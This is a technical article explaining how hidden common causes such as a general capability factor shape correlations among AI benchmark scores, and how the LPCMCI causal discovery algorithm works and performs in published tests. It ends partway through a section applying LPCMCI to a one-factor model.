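# Detecting hidden common causes among AI benchmark scores, and what a shared capability factor does to model comparisons

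## Benchmark scores, common causes and causal graphs

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. When developers release a model, they report its scores on many benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. One possible explanation is a hidden common cause, or latent confounder, which is an unmeasured variable that affects two or more measured ones and so makes them correlate. For AI models, the obvious candidate is a general capability that affects every score.

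Statisticians have several methods for finding hidden common causes without running experiments. One of them, LPCMCI, works on data ordered in time. AI benchmark scores seem suitable because models are released one after another. Before applying LPCMCI, researchers need to know what could explain a correlation between two benchmarks and what evidence would distinguish those explanations.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for four open models from 2024, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the Hugging Face website. Among the benchmarks, BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer. MATH here means the hardest level of a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro consists of exam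 questions from many subjects.

| Model | BBH | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46 | 12 | 5 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53 | 16 | 13 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 33 | 23 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 36 | 29 | 53 |

The four models rank in the same order in every column, so every pair of columns correlates. Four models are weak evidence, but the pattern also holds in larger tables. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough models in common, all 28 pairs correlated positively. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it.

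### What one correlation can mean

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave three possible explanations for a correlation between A and B: A causes B, B causes A, or a third factor causes both (*Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). In the last case, the third factor should "screen off" A from B, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about B from A. In the standard example, a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, and someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

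Suppose A is a coding score and B is a maths score. "A causes B" is then shorthand for the claim that the skill behind A helps with the tasks in B. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (Krishna, Naik and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. When Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, was trained further on 10,000 coding examples, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 9.78% to 19.18%. When the same model was trained on maths instead, its coding score fell from 21.55% to 20.50%. In this experiment, then, the causal arrow runs from coding to maths but not from maths to coding. Better reasoning may not explain the whole gain. Krishna and colleagues point out that the coding examples are about as long as maths solutions, and that a model picks up the habit of writing at a certain length.

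Other experiments test whether training on maths affects coding. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on maths problems alone. With reinforcement learning, where the model earned a reward for each correct final answer, its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. With supervised fine-tuning, where the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, the score fell to 21.9%. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on maths failed to generalise to code, and vice versa. Direct links between the two skills seem to depend heavily on the model and how it is trained, so they are a poor explanation for a correlation that appears nearly everywhere.

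A common cause, model size, explains the correlation between BBH and MATH scores better than the idea that skill at BBH produces skill at MATH. The two Qwen2.5 models in the table come from the same developer and generation, and the one with 14 billion parameters beats the one with 7 billion in all four columns. Release date works similarly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warns that general capability correlates with training compute and release date, so benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations.

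Reichenbach's list leaves out selection. A selection variable determines which cases enter the data, and this can create a correlation. Suppose that maths skill and coding skill were unrelated, that half of all models were strong at each, and that developers released only models strong in at least one. The quarter of models weak at both would never appear. Among the rest, every model weak at maths would be strong at coding, but only half of the models strong at maths would be. The published scores would be negatively correlated, although neither skill affects the other and nothing causes both.

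Real scores show a similar effect. In *BenchScope* (2026), MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR have a rank correlation of about +0.5 across the 4,576 models of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In a subset of 188 models, chosen because their subtask scores were public, the correlation is −0.635. A different mix of model sizes explains most of the reversal. Developers also select models before publishing scores, and the variants they reject never appear in the table. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites the case of Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a comparison platform before one release and published the best. In simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing just ten variants added roughly 100 points on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons.

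All of these explanations also assume that A and B are distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two overlapping regions on a dartboard. A dart that lands in one is more likely to be in the other, only because the regions overlap. Two benchmarks that share some of their questions would correlate for the same reason.

### Causal graphs

Researchers draw hypotheses like these as causal graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If two arrowheads meet at a variable on the path, that variable is a collider. Each graph implies a set of conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent if they carry no information about each other once certain other variables are known.

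*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) describes three basic graphs that combine to form larger ones. In the table below, M is the middle variable.

| Graph | Benchmark example | A and B if M is unknown | A and B once M is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → M → B | general ability → instruction following → maths | dependent | independent |
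| Fork: A ← M → B | coding score ← model size → maths score | dependent | independent |
| Collider: A → M ← B | maths skill → decision to release ← coding skill | independent | dependent |

In the chain, A affects B only through M, so A and B are unrelated among models with the same value of M. In the fork, A and B are related only because M affects both, so the relationship disappears among models of the same size. In the collider, by contrast, maths and coding skill are unrelated at first but become related when the analyst looks only at released models, as in the selection example above. Looking only at cases that share some later effect of M has the same result.

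Jin and colleagues inferred the chain in the table from leaderboard scores. They also checked its second arrow, from instruction following to maths, by fine-tuning four models on IFEval. The IFEval score rose sharply in all four, but MATH rose only in the two Qwen models, from 23 to 28 and from 29 to 32. Llama-3-8B stayed at 5, and Gemma-2-9B, which was not among the models behind the inferred chain, slipped from 13 to 12. The arrow therefore has some support in the Qwen family and none in the Llama or Gemma families.

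The chain and the fork imply the same independences, so a researcher cannot use them to tell "A affects B through M" from "M affects both A and B", however many models they collect. Telling these apart requires an experiment or knowledge of the time order. Only the collider has a distinct pattern, so methods like LPCMCI depend on finding colliders.

With real scores, analysts usually check conditional independence by means of a partial correlation, the correlation left between two variables after removing the linear effect of others. For a single third variable M the formula is

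r(A,B given M) = [r(A,B) − r(A,M) × r(B,M)] / √[(1 − r(A,M)²) × (1 − r(B,M)²)].

If M is the only link between A and B, and the relations are linear, their partial correlation controlling for M is zero. *BenchScope* reports a partial rank correlation of +0.32 between MATH and MuSR after controlling for the logarithm of model size, in the 3,502 models whose size could be extracted. Size accounts for only part of the association. A partial correlation can mislead when relations are curved, which is a concern with scores that flatten out as they approach 100%.

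Inferring a causal graph from independences requires further assumptions. One is faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the data reflects the causal graph rather than effects that cancel exactly. For example, a training method might improve a model's reasoning, which adds five points to its science score, but also make it forget facts, which takes five points away. The method would then be uncorrelated with the science score despite affecting it in two ways, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would leave both effects out of the graph. Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier (2022), in *Survey and Evaluation of Causal Discovery Methods for Time Series*, consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but add that without faithfulness nothing guarantees that the inferred graph resembles the true one.

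Many methods also assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the data include every common cause. Benchmark tables violate this assumption because they have no column for general capability and often none for model size or training data. LPCMCI doesn't require causal sufficiency, and its output has edge marks for hidden common causes and for relationships the data leave undetermined.

### The one-factor model

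The simplest model with a hidden common cause has one shared factor, g, and one equation per benchmark:

score_b = loading_b × g + specific part_b

The loading is how strongly the benchmark's score depends on g. The specific part covers everything else, including skills that only this benchmark needs, luck, and errors in the answer key. The specific parts are independent of g and of one another. For convenience, we rescale g and all the scores to mean 0 and variance 1.

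Suppose coding and maths both have loadings of 0.9. Since the specific parts are unrelated, the two scores vary together only through g, and their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, it would be 0.45. Putting g in the place of M in the partial correlation formula makes the numerator 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so g screens the scores off from each other, as the middle of a fork should. But nobody has measured g, so nobody can hold it fixed. Loadings of 0.9 are high but plausible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports loadings above 0.76 for all ten benchmarks in an analysis of 156 models.

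The model at the other extreme gives each benchmark its own factor, and these factors are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes this as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, and the correlations in Krakauer's data contradict it.

The one-factor equation can fit even if g does not exist inside the models. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Psychometric g is usually computed as the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardised scores that captures the most variance. This component can be computed from any table of scores, and it summarises the correlations but is not itself a cause.

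Benchmark scores can fit a one-factor model even when they have dozens of hidden common causes and no single one drives them all, as an old argument by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson shows. Suppose that models have 100 unrelated skills, and that each benchmark draws equally on 81 of them, picked at random. Any two benchmarks then share 65.6 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 65.6/81, or 0.81. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.9 would produce the same correlations.

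Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Measured variables can also be mistaken for g. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in leaderboard data is largely a proxy for model size.

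Experiments can distinguish a factor that causes benchmark scores from one that only summarizes them. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) calls a factor model "basic" if it merely fits the correlations and "structural" if outside influences reach the scores only through the factor and the scores affect nothing further. The structural version can be tested, because if a treatment works only through the factor, its effect on each score, divided by that score's loading, must be the same for every benchmark. Such a treatment cannot raise one score and lower another when both loadings are positive.

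Huan and colleagues in effect ran such a treatment. Their supervised fine-tuning on maths raised the Qwen model's score on AIME24, a competition maths test, from 13.0% to 52.0%, while its IFEval score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. A second supervised version, trained on answers that the larger model gave with its thinking mode off, scored 41.4% on IFEval. If both benchmarks load positively on g, training cannot affect them only through g. One factor may still summarise the differences between models very well.

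### What a hidden common cause changes

Whether raising a model's AIME24 score also raises its IFEval score depends on how the developer raises it, so a correlation between the two scores is not enough to predict the result. IFEval should rise if maths skill helps with instruction following, or if the developer improves something that both scores depend on. Training that acts on the maths score alone leaves IFEval unchanged or lowers it. In Huan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised AIME24 to 55.7% and left IFEval almost unchanged, at 70.0%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model on the same maths problems produced a slightly smaller gain on AIME24, but IFEval fell by 27 points.

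The claim that model 1 scored higher than model 2 on benchmark A only compares two recorded results, and it requires no assumption about what would happen if somebody changed either model. Qwen2.5-14B scored 29% on MATH and Llama-3-8B scored 5%, and that remains true whether the difference came from size, a general capability or extensive practice on competition problems. Measurement noise and the private testing of variants can make such a gap weak evidence about the underlying abilities, but they would do so even if the two models' scores on other benchmarks shared no cause with their scores on A.

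## How LPCMCI detects a hidden common cause

LPCMCI is a causal discovery algorithm that takes a table of measurements and returns a causal graph. Gerhardus and Runge designed it in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) for quantities measured at regular intervals, such as river levels or temperatures. It is a constraint-based method, meaning it runs many tests of conditional independence and keeps only the causal relations compatible with the results. It infers hidden causes from colliders and from the order of events in time.

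### From FCI to LPCMCI

LPCMCI is based on Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues published in 1995. FCI works on data without a time order and allows for hidden common causes. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables, then tests each pair for independence, holding no other variables fixed at first, then one, then two, and so on. If a pair tests as independent, FCI deletes that pair's edge and records the variables it held fixed, called its separating set.

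Next, FCI looks for colliders. Suppose A and C each have an edge to B but none to each other. If B is not in the separating set of A and C, B must be a collider, so FCI puts an arrowhead at B on both edges. It then runs a second, wider search to delete edges that the first one missed, and applies further rules to determine as many of the remaining edge ends as the independences allow.

To use FCI on a time series, an analyst treats each variable at each time lag as a separate point in the graph, so X(t), the current value of X, and X(t−1), the value one step earlier, are two points. Each time step then supplies one sample. tsFCI (Entner and Hoyer, 2010) adds two kinds of information. An effect cannot come before its cause, so some arrowheads are known from the start. And if the same causal relations hold at every time step, which is called causal stationarity, the edge from X(t−1) to Y(t)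 must match the edge from X(t−2) to Y(t−1). SVAR-FCI (Malinsky and Spirtes, 2018) also deletes all the time-shifted copies of an edge as soon as it deletes one of them.

SVAR-FCI still misses many true edges when the series are autocorrelated, meaning that each value resembles the one before it, as in most time series. Gerhardus and Runge traced the problem to weak independence tests and took the remedy from PCMCI, Runge's earlier method, which assumes there are no hidden common causes. PCMCI tests whether two variables are independent while holding their known causes fixed. LPCMCI (Latent PCMCI) does the same when some of the causes may be hidden, which is harder because the algorithm has to identify some causes before it has finished testing.

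### How to read the edges

All these methods return a partial ancestral graph (PAG). In an edge between A and B, each end has a mark. An arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A, directly or indirectly. A tail (a plain line end) at A means that A causes B, directly or indirectly. A circle means that the data do not determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

| Edge | Read aloud | What remains open |
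|---|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, and B does not cause A | whether a hidden common cause also links them |
| A ↔ B | neither causes the other, so a hidden common cause links them | what the hidden cause is, and whether there are several |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A | whether A causes B, a hidden cause affects both, or both are true |
| A o-o B | A and B are linked | which causes which, if either does, and whether a hidden cause is involved |

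A and B have an edge exactly when no set of measured variables makes them independent. LPCMCI can also print an x at the end of an edge when its rules contradict each other, which indicates too little data or a false assumption.

A → edge does not rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose that coding skill improves maths scores and that model size raises both, but the table has no column for size. The two scores then have both a direct link and a hidden common cause. A PAG has only one edge per pair, and the tail at coding is correct because coding does affect maths. The correct output is therefore coding → maths, with no sign of the hidden cause. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes the same point about FCI, whose correct output never marks a confounded pair ↔ if the pair also has a causal link. So although a ↔ edge is evidence of a hidden common cause, its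 absence is not evidence against one.

We can read ↔ as a hidden common cause only if there is also no selection bias, which can link two variables that neither affect each other nor share a cause.

### An example with two series

Gerhardus and Runge illustrate the method with a small simulated system. Two of its series, X and Y, each depend on their own past and share a hidden cause, L:

X(t) = 0.9 × X(t−1) + 0.6 × L(t) + noise

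Y(t) = 0.9 × Y(t−1) + 0.6 × L(t) + noise

L takes a new random value at every step and affects X and Y only at that step. Nobody records L, and neither X nor Y affects the other, so the correct result is X(t) ↔ Y(t).

The table below lists the tests that lead to this conclusion. The correlation values are for the case where L and both noise terms have variance 1.

| Pair | Held fixed | Partial correlation | Reason |
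|---|---|---|---|
| X(t−1) and Y(t) | nothing | 0.24 | L(t−1) affects X(t−1), and affects Y(t) through Y(t−1) |
| X(t−1) and Y(t) | Y(t−1) | 0 | Y(t−1) blocks that path |
| X(t−1) and Y(t) | Y(t−1) and X(t) | −0.24 | X(t) is a collider, and holding it fixed opens a path |
| X(t) and Y(t) | X(t−1) and Y(t−1) | 0.26 | L(t) affects both |

Two kinds of path run from X(t−1) to Y(t). The first goes back through the earlier hidden value, as in X(t−1) ← L(t−1) → Y(t−1) → Y(t). Holding Y(t−1) fixed blocks this path and the longer ones through older values, because they all reach Y(t) through Y(t−1). The second, X(t−1) → X(t) ← L(t) → Y(t), has a collider at X(t), so it is already blocked unless X(t) is held fixed. X(t−1) and Y(t) are therefore independent given Y(t−1), and the algorithm deletes the edge between them.

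Two edges remain after all the tests. X(t−1) and X(t) are always dependent because X(t−1) causes X(t). X(t) and Y(t) are always dependent because they share the hidden cause L(t), which the tests cannot hold fixed. X(t) is therefore in the middle, with one edge to X(t−1) and another to Y(t).

X(t−1) and Y(t) are independent given Y(t−1) alone. If X(t) were the middle of a chain or a fork between them, they could be independent only with X(t) held fixed. So X(t) must be a collider, and the edge between X(t) and Y(t) has an arrowhead at X(t), which means X(t) does not cause Y(t).

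The same reasoning works with the series swapped. Y(t−1) and X(t) are independent given X(t−1), and Y(t) is not in that separating set, so it is a collider too. The edge gets its second arrowhead and becomes X(t) ↔ Y(t). Neither series causes the other, yet they stay dependent, so something unmeasured must affect both.

This argument for a collider requires past values of each series. X(t−1) affects X(t) but has no separate route to Y(t), so the analyst can check whether X passes anything on to Y. With only the current values of X and Y, the result would be X o-o Y. The argument also requires that L(t) not depend on L(t−1). If it did, the path X(t−1) ← L(t−1) → L(t) → Y(t) would stay open whatever measured variables the analyst held fixed, so X(t−1) and Y(t) would keep their edge and the argument would fail.

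In many of the 500 simulated datasets for this example, SVAR-FCI missed the link between X(t) and Y(t), and when it found the link it usually failed to orient it. To decide whether X(t) is a collider, the program searches for every small set that separates X(t−1) from Y(t) and counts how often X(t) belongs to it. It found one correct set, Y(t−1), and one incorrect set, X(t). Because X(t) was in one of the two sets, the count was tied and the program left the edge unoriented.

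X(t) appears to separate them because two correlations cancel. Holding X(t) fixed opens the path through the collider, which contributes a negative correlation, while the path through Y(t−1) stays open and contributes a positive one. The two cancel exactly because both series have the same coefficient, 0.9. This is a small violation of faithfulness. LPCMCI avoids it by also holding the known parents X(t−2) and Y(t−1) fixed in the same test. Only the collider path then remains open, and the partial correlation is about −0.18. With 500 time steps, a test at the 1% level detects partial correlations above about 0.12 in absolute value.

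### What the algorithm does

The user supplies the data, a maximum time lag, a significance level, an independence test and the number of preliminary rounds (k). LPCMCI then runs the following steps.

1. It connects every pair of points within the time window. An edge between different time steps starts as o→, with the arrowhead at the later point, because the later value cannot cause the earlier one. An edge within a time step starts as o-o.
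2. It tests the edges, beginning with the links between each series and its own past, then links within a time step, then longer lags. It tries small sets of held-fixed variables first. If a test finds no significant dependence, it deletes the edge and all its time-shifted copies.
3. After each batch of deletions it orients what it can among the lagged edges. Any parents it has identified join the variables held fixed in later tests. Variables that it has ruled out as causes drop out of the search. Testing then starts again from the smallest sets, and the full set of orientation rules follows once this search is complete.
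4. It restores the complete graph but remembers the parents it found, and repeats steps 2 and 3. It does this for k rounds in all.
5. It runs steps 2 and 3 one last time, followed by a wider search for false edges between variables that do not cause each other.

FCI and SVAR-FCI finish deleting edges before making any final orientations. LPCMCI alternates between deleting and orienting edges, so it needs new orientation rules that are valid while false edges remain in the graph. In the example, it soon finds that X(t−2) and X(t) are independent given X(t−1). This means X(t−1) is not a collider between them and must cause at least one of them. It cannot cause X(t−2), which came earlier, so it causes X(t). LPCMCI can then use X(t−1) as a known parent of X(t) in later tests.

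Known parents help because an edge has to survive every test. A single test that fails to find a real dependence is enough to delete a true edge, so what matters is the weakest result over all the sets tried. Gerhardus and Runge define the effect size of a link between A and B as this minimum. They measure dependence with conditional mutual information, I(A; B | S), which is zero when A and B are independent given the set S. Their first theorem states that

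min I(A; B | S and the parents of A and B) ≥ min I(A; B | S),

where each minimum is over all the sets S that a search could try. The minimum on the left cannot be smaller, because it covers only those sets that include the parents, while the one on the right covers these and all others. It is strictly larger under mild conditions, for example when B has another parent that is unrelated to A. That parent makes B vary for reasons that have nothing to do with A, and holding it fixed removes the variation.

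Suppose that X in the example has a coefficient of 0.9 on its own past and Y has a coefficient of 0.3. The plain correlation between X(t) and Y(t) is then 0.15. The partial correlation, with X(t−1) and Y(t−1) held fixed, is 0.26, because it uses only each series' new movement at time t, and L(t) is a larger part of that movement than of the full values. When both coefficients are 0.9, the plain correlation is no lower than the partial one, but estimates of it vary much more from one dataset to the next because neighbouring values largely repeat each other.

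Holding an extra variable fixed can make A and B dependent if that variable is a collider. Gerhardus and Runge prove that if A and B are independent given some set of variables, they remain independent when ancestors of A or B (their direct and indirect causes) are added to the set. This guarantee doesn't cover a variable wrongly identified as a parent, so an early mistake can make later tests unreliable.

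The preliminary rounds reduce early mistakes. In the example, a third series, Z, depends on Y(t−1). SVAR-FCI often deleted this true edge after a weak test. Y(t−1) was then no longer a candidate, so nothing could block the path from Y(t−2) to Z(t), and a false edge between them remained. LPCMCI made the same mistake in its first round. In the second round, it held the known parents fixed from the start, kept the true edge and deleted the false one.

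Hidden causes make the wider search in step 5 necessary. If A causes B but has no edge to it in the true graph, holding the parents of B fixed is enough to separate them. If neither causes the other, separating them may require holding more distant variables fixed, which the first search does not include.

### Maximum lag, significance level and test

The maximum lag sets the length of the time window, and any window that is long enough gives the same true graph unless some variables are hidden. In that case, a longer window can remove an edge that belongs in the graph for a shorter one, even with perfect data, because the additional past values can separate a pair of variables that the values in the shorter window could not. Two people who run LPCMCI with different maximum lags may therefore get different graphs that are both correct. For this reason, Gerhardus and Runge treat the lag as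 part of the question the analyst asks.

The significance level, α, determines how strong a dependence must be for LPCMCI to keep an edge. LPCMCI deletes an edge when the p-value is above α, so it treats a lack of evidence for dependence as independence. With a strict level such as 0.01 and few time steps, it deletes many true edges. A looser level keeps more true edges but also more false ones. Both missing and false parents also affect the tests that follow.

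Most published experiments test independence with partial correlation, which assumes that relations are linear. Gerhardus and Runge also tried a test based on Gaussian processes, a flexible way to fit curves, and found that LPCMCI had a similar advantage over SVAR-FCI. The theory allows any valid test and any type of data.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Gerhardus and Runge prove that LPCMCI is sound and complete. Sound means that every arrowhead and tail in the output is correct. Complete means that the output has no circle that the independences and the time order could have settled. The proof needs all of these conditions:

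- Each variable at each time step is a function of its causes and a noise term of its own, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The causes lie no more than a fixed number of steps back.
- The causal relations are the same at every time step.
- There are no causal cycles, such as A affecting B and B affecting A within one time step.
- The data are faithful to the causal graph.
- No selection variable decides which cases enter the data.
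- Every independence test gives the right answer.

LPCMCI does not assume causal sufficiency or linearity, and it sets no limit on the number of hidden variables or on what they affect. This makes it unusually general, but its output is less informative. Even with perfect tests, the graph can contain circles, and a → edge does not rule out a hidden common cause.

The last condition never holds with real data. A test on a few hundred time steps will sometimes miss a real dependence and sometimes find one by chance, and the theorem does not cover how much a few wrong tests affect the result. Faithfulness can also fail partially, when the graph has an edge that the data hardly show. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing causal discovery methods, simulates this with paths that nearly cancel and with real effects that shrink towards zero. The selection condition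 is especially doubtful for published AI scores, because developers choose which models to release.

### Accuracy in the original tests

The guarantee covers only perfect tests, so accuracy on finite data has to be measured in experiments. Gerhardus and Runge generated random systems in which each series depended on its own past, with about as many links between series as there were series. They hid 30% of the variables, ran the algorithms on 500 systems with 500 time steps each, and compared the results with the correct PAGs. Recall is the share of true edges or marks that a method finds, and precision is the share of its reported edges or marks that are true.

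Without autocorrelation, LPCMCI and SVAR-FCI performed about equally well. Above an autocorrelation of 0.5, SVAR-FCI's recall dropped sharply, but LPCMCI's did not. With four preliminary rounds, LPCMCI's recall of edge marks was more than 0.4 higher than SVAR-FCI's for links within a time step and about 0.1 higher for lagged links. Its precision was slightly lower for links within a time step, and higher for lagged links when autocorrelation was strong. The first extra round produced most of the improvement from extra rounds.

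An alternative to LPCMCI is to remove the autocorrelation first and then run SVAR-FCI on what remains. Gerhardus and Runge tried two ways of doing this, and both raised recall, though not to LPCMCI's level, but also produced more false edges. Recall fell for every method as the number of variables grew, and it fell steeply in autocorrelated data as the share of hidden variables increased.

Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked how LPCMCI would perform on discrete variables and on data without a time order. One expected it to do worse than FCI on data without a time order, and the results in the published supplement partly confirm this. With no preliminary rounds, LPCMCI matched FCI. With four, it found more true links, but its precision fell and its rate of false edges sometimes exceeded the intended rate. Gerhardus and Runge suspect that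 extra rounds add false parents, which the algorithm then holds fixed in later tests. Four rounds also made the results worse on discrete variables with only a few possible values, even with 2,000 time steps.

The reviewers also wanted a test on real data, and the published version has one. It uses the daily flow of three rivers in southern Germany from 2017 to 2019: the Iller at Kempten, the Danube at Dillingen and the Isar at Lenggries. Water from Kempten reaches Dillingen within about a day, so the correct graph has Iller → Danube within the same time step. The Isar joins the Danube further downstream and affects neither of the other two measurements. Rain, which the data don't include, can be a hidden common cause of all three flows.

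| Link within the same day | Expected | Result at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Iller and Danube | → | ↔ with no preliminary rounds (wrong), → with one to four rounds |
| Iller and Isar | ↔ or no edge | ↔ in every run |
| Isar and Danube | ↔ or no edge | Isar → Danube with three or four rounds (wrong) |

LPCMCI was built to find links like the ↔ edge between the Iller and the Isar, two rivers that do not affect each other but rise together because of the weather. But while the first preliminary round corrected one wrong link, the third introduced a false one from the Isar to the Danube. At α = 0.05 that false link also appeared with one and two rounds. A user who didn't know the map could not have told which arrow to trust. The → edge from the Iller to the Danube is correct, but it doesn't indicate that the two rivers also share a cause, though rain probably affects both.

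SVAR-FCI did not make these errors, but at every significance level from 0.01 to 0.5 it linked the Iller to each of the other rivers with o-o, which leaves open both the direction of causation and whether there is a hidden common cause. Gerhardus and Runge add that heavy rain produces extreme flows, so the river data probably violate stationarity.

### Independent tests

An early independent test of LPCMCI produced much lower figures. Reiser (2022), in *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders*, wanted to apply the algorithm to a person's records of mood, sleep and weather, and first tried it on simulated data with similar properties. He generated 4,000 systems of 11 variables, hid three variables in each, and gave the algorithm 500 time steps. The significance level that gave the best overall score was 0.26, far looser than the usual 0.01 or 0.05.

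| Type of link | Edges: precision | Edges: recall | Marks: precision | Marks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A series and its own past | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Two series, same time step | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Two series, different time steps | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The overall score, which combines precision and recall for edges and marks, was 0.53. Random guessing scored 0.20, and a perfect result would score 1. The marks matter most for finding hidden causes, because a ↔ edge requires two correct arrowheads. The ↔ edge in the example lies within a time step, where only about a third of the marks LPCMCI reported were correct. Reiser advises treating LPCMCI's output as uncertain and using it mainly to decide which experiments to run.

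A more recent comparison suggests that LPCMCI's performance depends heavily on how the hidden causes are arranged. In *LUCID*, Fesanghary (2026) tested LPCMCI alongside his own competing method on several families of simulated systems. Each hidden cause affected only a few variables in some families, while a few hidden factors affected many variables in others. He scored the results using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for directed edges at the correct lag.

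LPCMCI scored between 0.40 and 0.71 when the hidden causes were local, but only 0.15 to 0.30 when they were widespread. It averaged 0.355 over nine families, while PCMCI+, a method from the same group that assumes no hidden common causes, averaged 0.376 on the same nine. LPCMCI found about two thirds of the true directed edges, but fewer than a quarter of the edges it reported were true. On a tenth family, with 24 variables and dense hidden influences, it ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes.

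These scores do not measure how well LPCMCI detects hidden causes. Fesanghary left ↔ edges out of the scoring, so LPCMCI gained nothing from finding one except avoiding a false arrow. He also counted o→ as a claim that the first variable causes the second. When only a hidden cause links two variables, o→ is correct but incomplete, yet this scoring counts it as an error. He warns against taking the figure as a full assessment. The figure is still fair evidence that someone who uses LPCMCI to find direct effects among variables with widespread hidden causes will get many false ones.

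Other studies from 2026 examine what happens when assumptions fail, but they provide less information about LPCMCI. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 time-series methods under eight conditions, including hidden common causes, measurement error, changing noise levels and trends. PCMCI was the only constraint-based method tested. The study did not include LPCMCI, FCI or SVAR-FCI, and none of the 11 methods was designed to handle hidden common causes.

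No method was best in every condition, but those based on neural networks did best in most. With linear data, every method performed much worse when the series contained a trend and seasonal swings. LPCMCI also relies on stationarity, which is a reason to expect the same problem, but this experiment does not show how large it would be. *Causal-Audit* (2026) summarises another comparison, of eight time-series methods, in which constraint-based methods handled moderate changes over time but performed worse when there were hidden common causes.

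The most direct evidence on ↔ edges comes from a test of FCI, not LPCMCI, on data with no time order. Blöbaum and colleagues hid variables from datasets with a known causal graph and checked which pairs FCI marked ↔. They counted a pair as confounded if a hidden variable affected both members, even if one also caused the other. A correct FCI output cannot mark causally linked pairs as ↔, so they also scored the pairs without a causal link separately.

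| Data | F1 for FCI, all pairs | F1 for FCI, pairs with no causal link |
|---|---|---|
| 40 simulated datasets | 0.197 | 0.209 |
| 5 partly simulated networks, with influential variables hidden | 0.202 | 0.228 |
| 14 benchmark datasets, with a random 15% of variables hidden | 0.064 | 0.075 |

FCI scores barely higher on the pairs it could in principle have marked correctly. Some of the shortfall comes from confounded pairs that FCI leaves undecided, as o→ or o-o, which count as misses even though the marks aren't wrong. The problem is also hard for other approaches. FoundCause, a neural network that Blöbaum and colleagues trained to detect hidden causes, scored 0.299, 0.152 and 0.087 on all pairs in the same three settings.

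LPCMCI uses the time order, so it may do better than FCI did here. Neither the original simulations nor Reiser's report the accuracy of its ↔ edges separately from other marks, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

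## What LPCMCI returns when one factor drives every benchmark

Suppose that the one-factor model is exactly right. A single general capability, g, drives every benchmark score, and no benchmark affects any other. Suppose also that g carries over from one time step to the next:

g(t) = φ × g(t−1) + a new random part

score_b(t) = loading_b × g(t) + specific part_b(t)

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the persistence of g. General capability should have high persistence, because developers build each model on what they learned from earlier ones. Even with unlimited data, LPCMCI's output would not show that g exists. This conclusion follows from Gerhardus and Runge's definitions and rules, not from an experiment.

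### Why the graph is complete

LPCMCI keeps an edge between two points exactly when no set of measured variables separates them. Take a maths score at one step and a coding score at the next. One path between them is

maths(t−1) ← g(t−1) → g(t) → coding(t).

No set of measured scores can block this path, because only g(t−1) and g(t) lie between the two scores. The same is true for longer lags, for a score and its own past, and for two scores at the same step, which g(t) links directly. Under faithfulness, two scores joined by an open path are dependent, so every correct test finds a dependence and LPCMCI deletes no edges.

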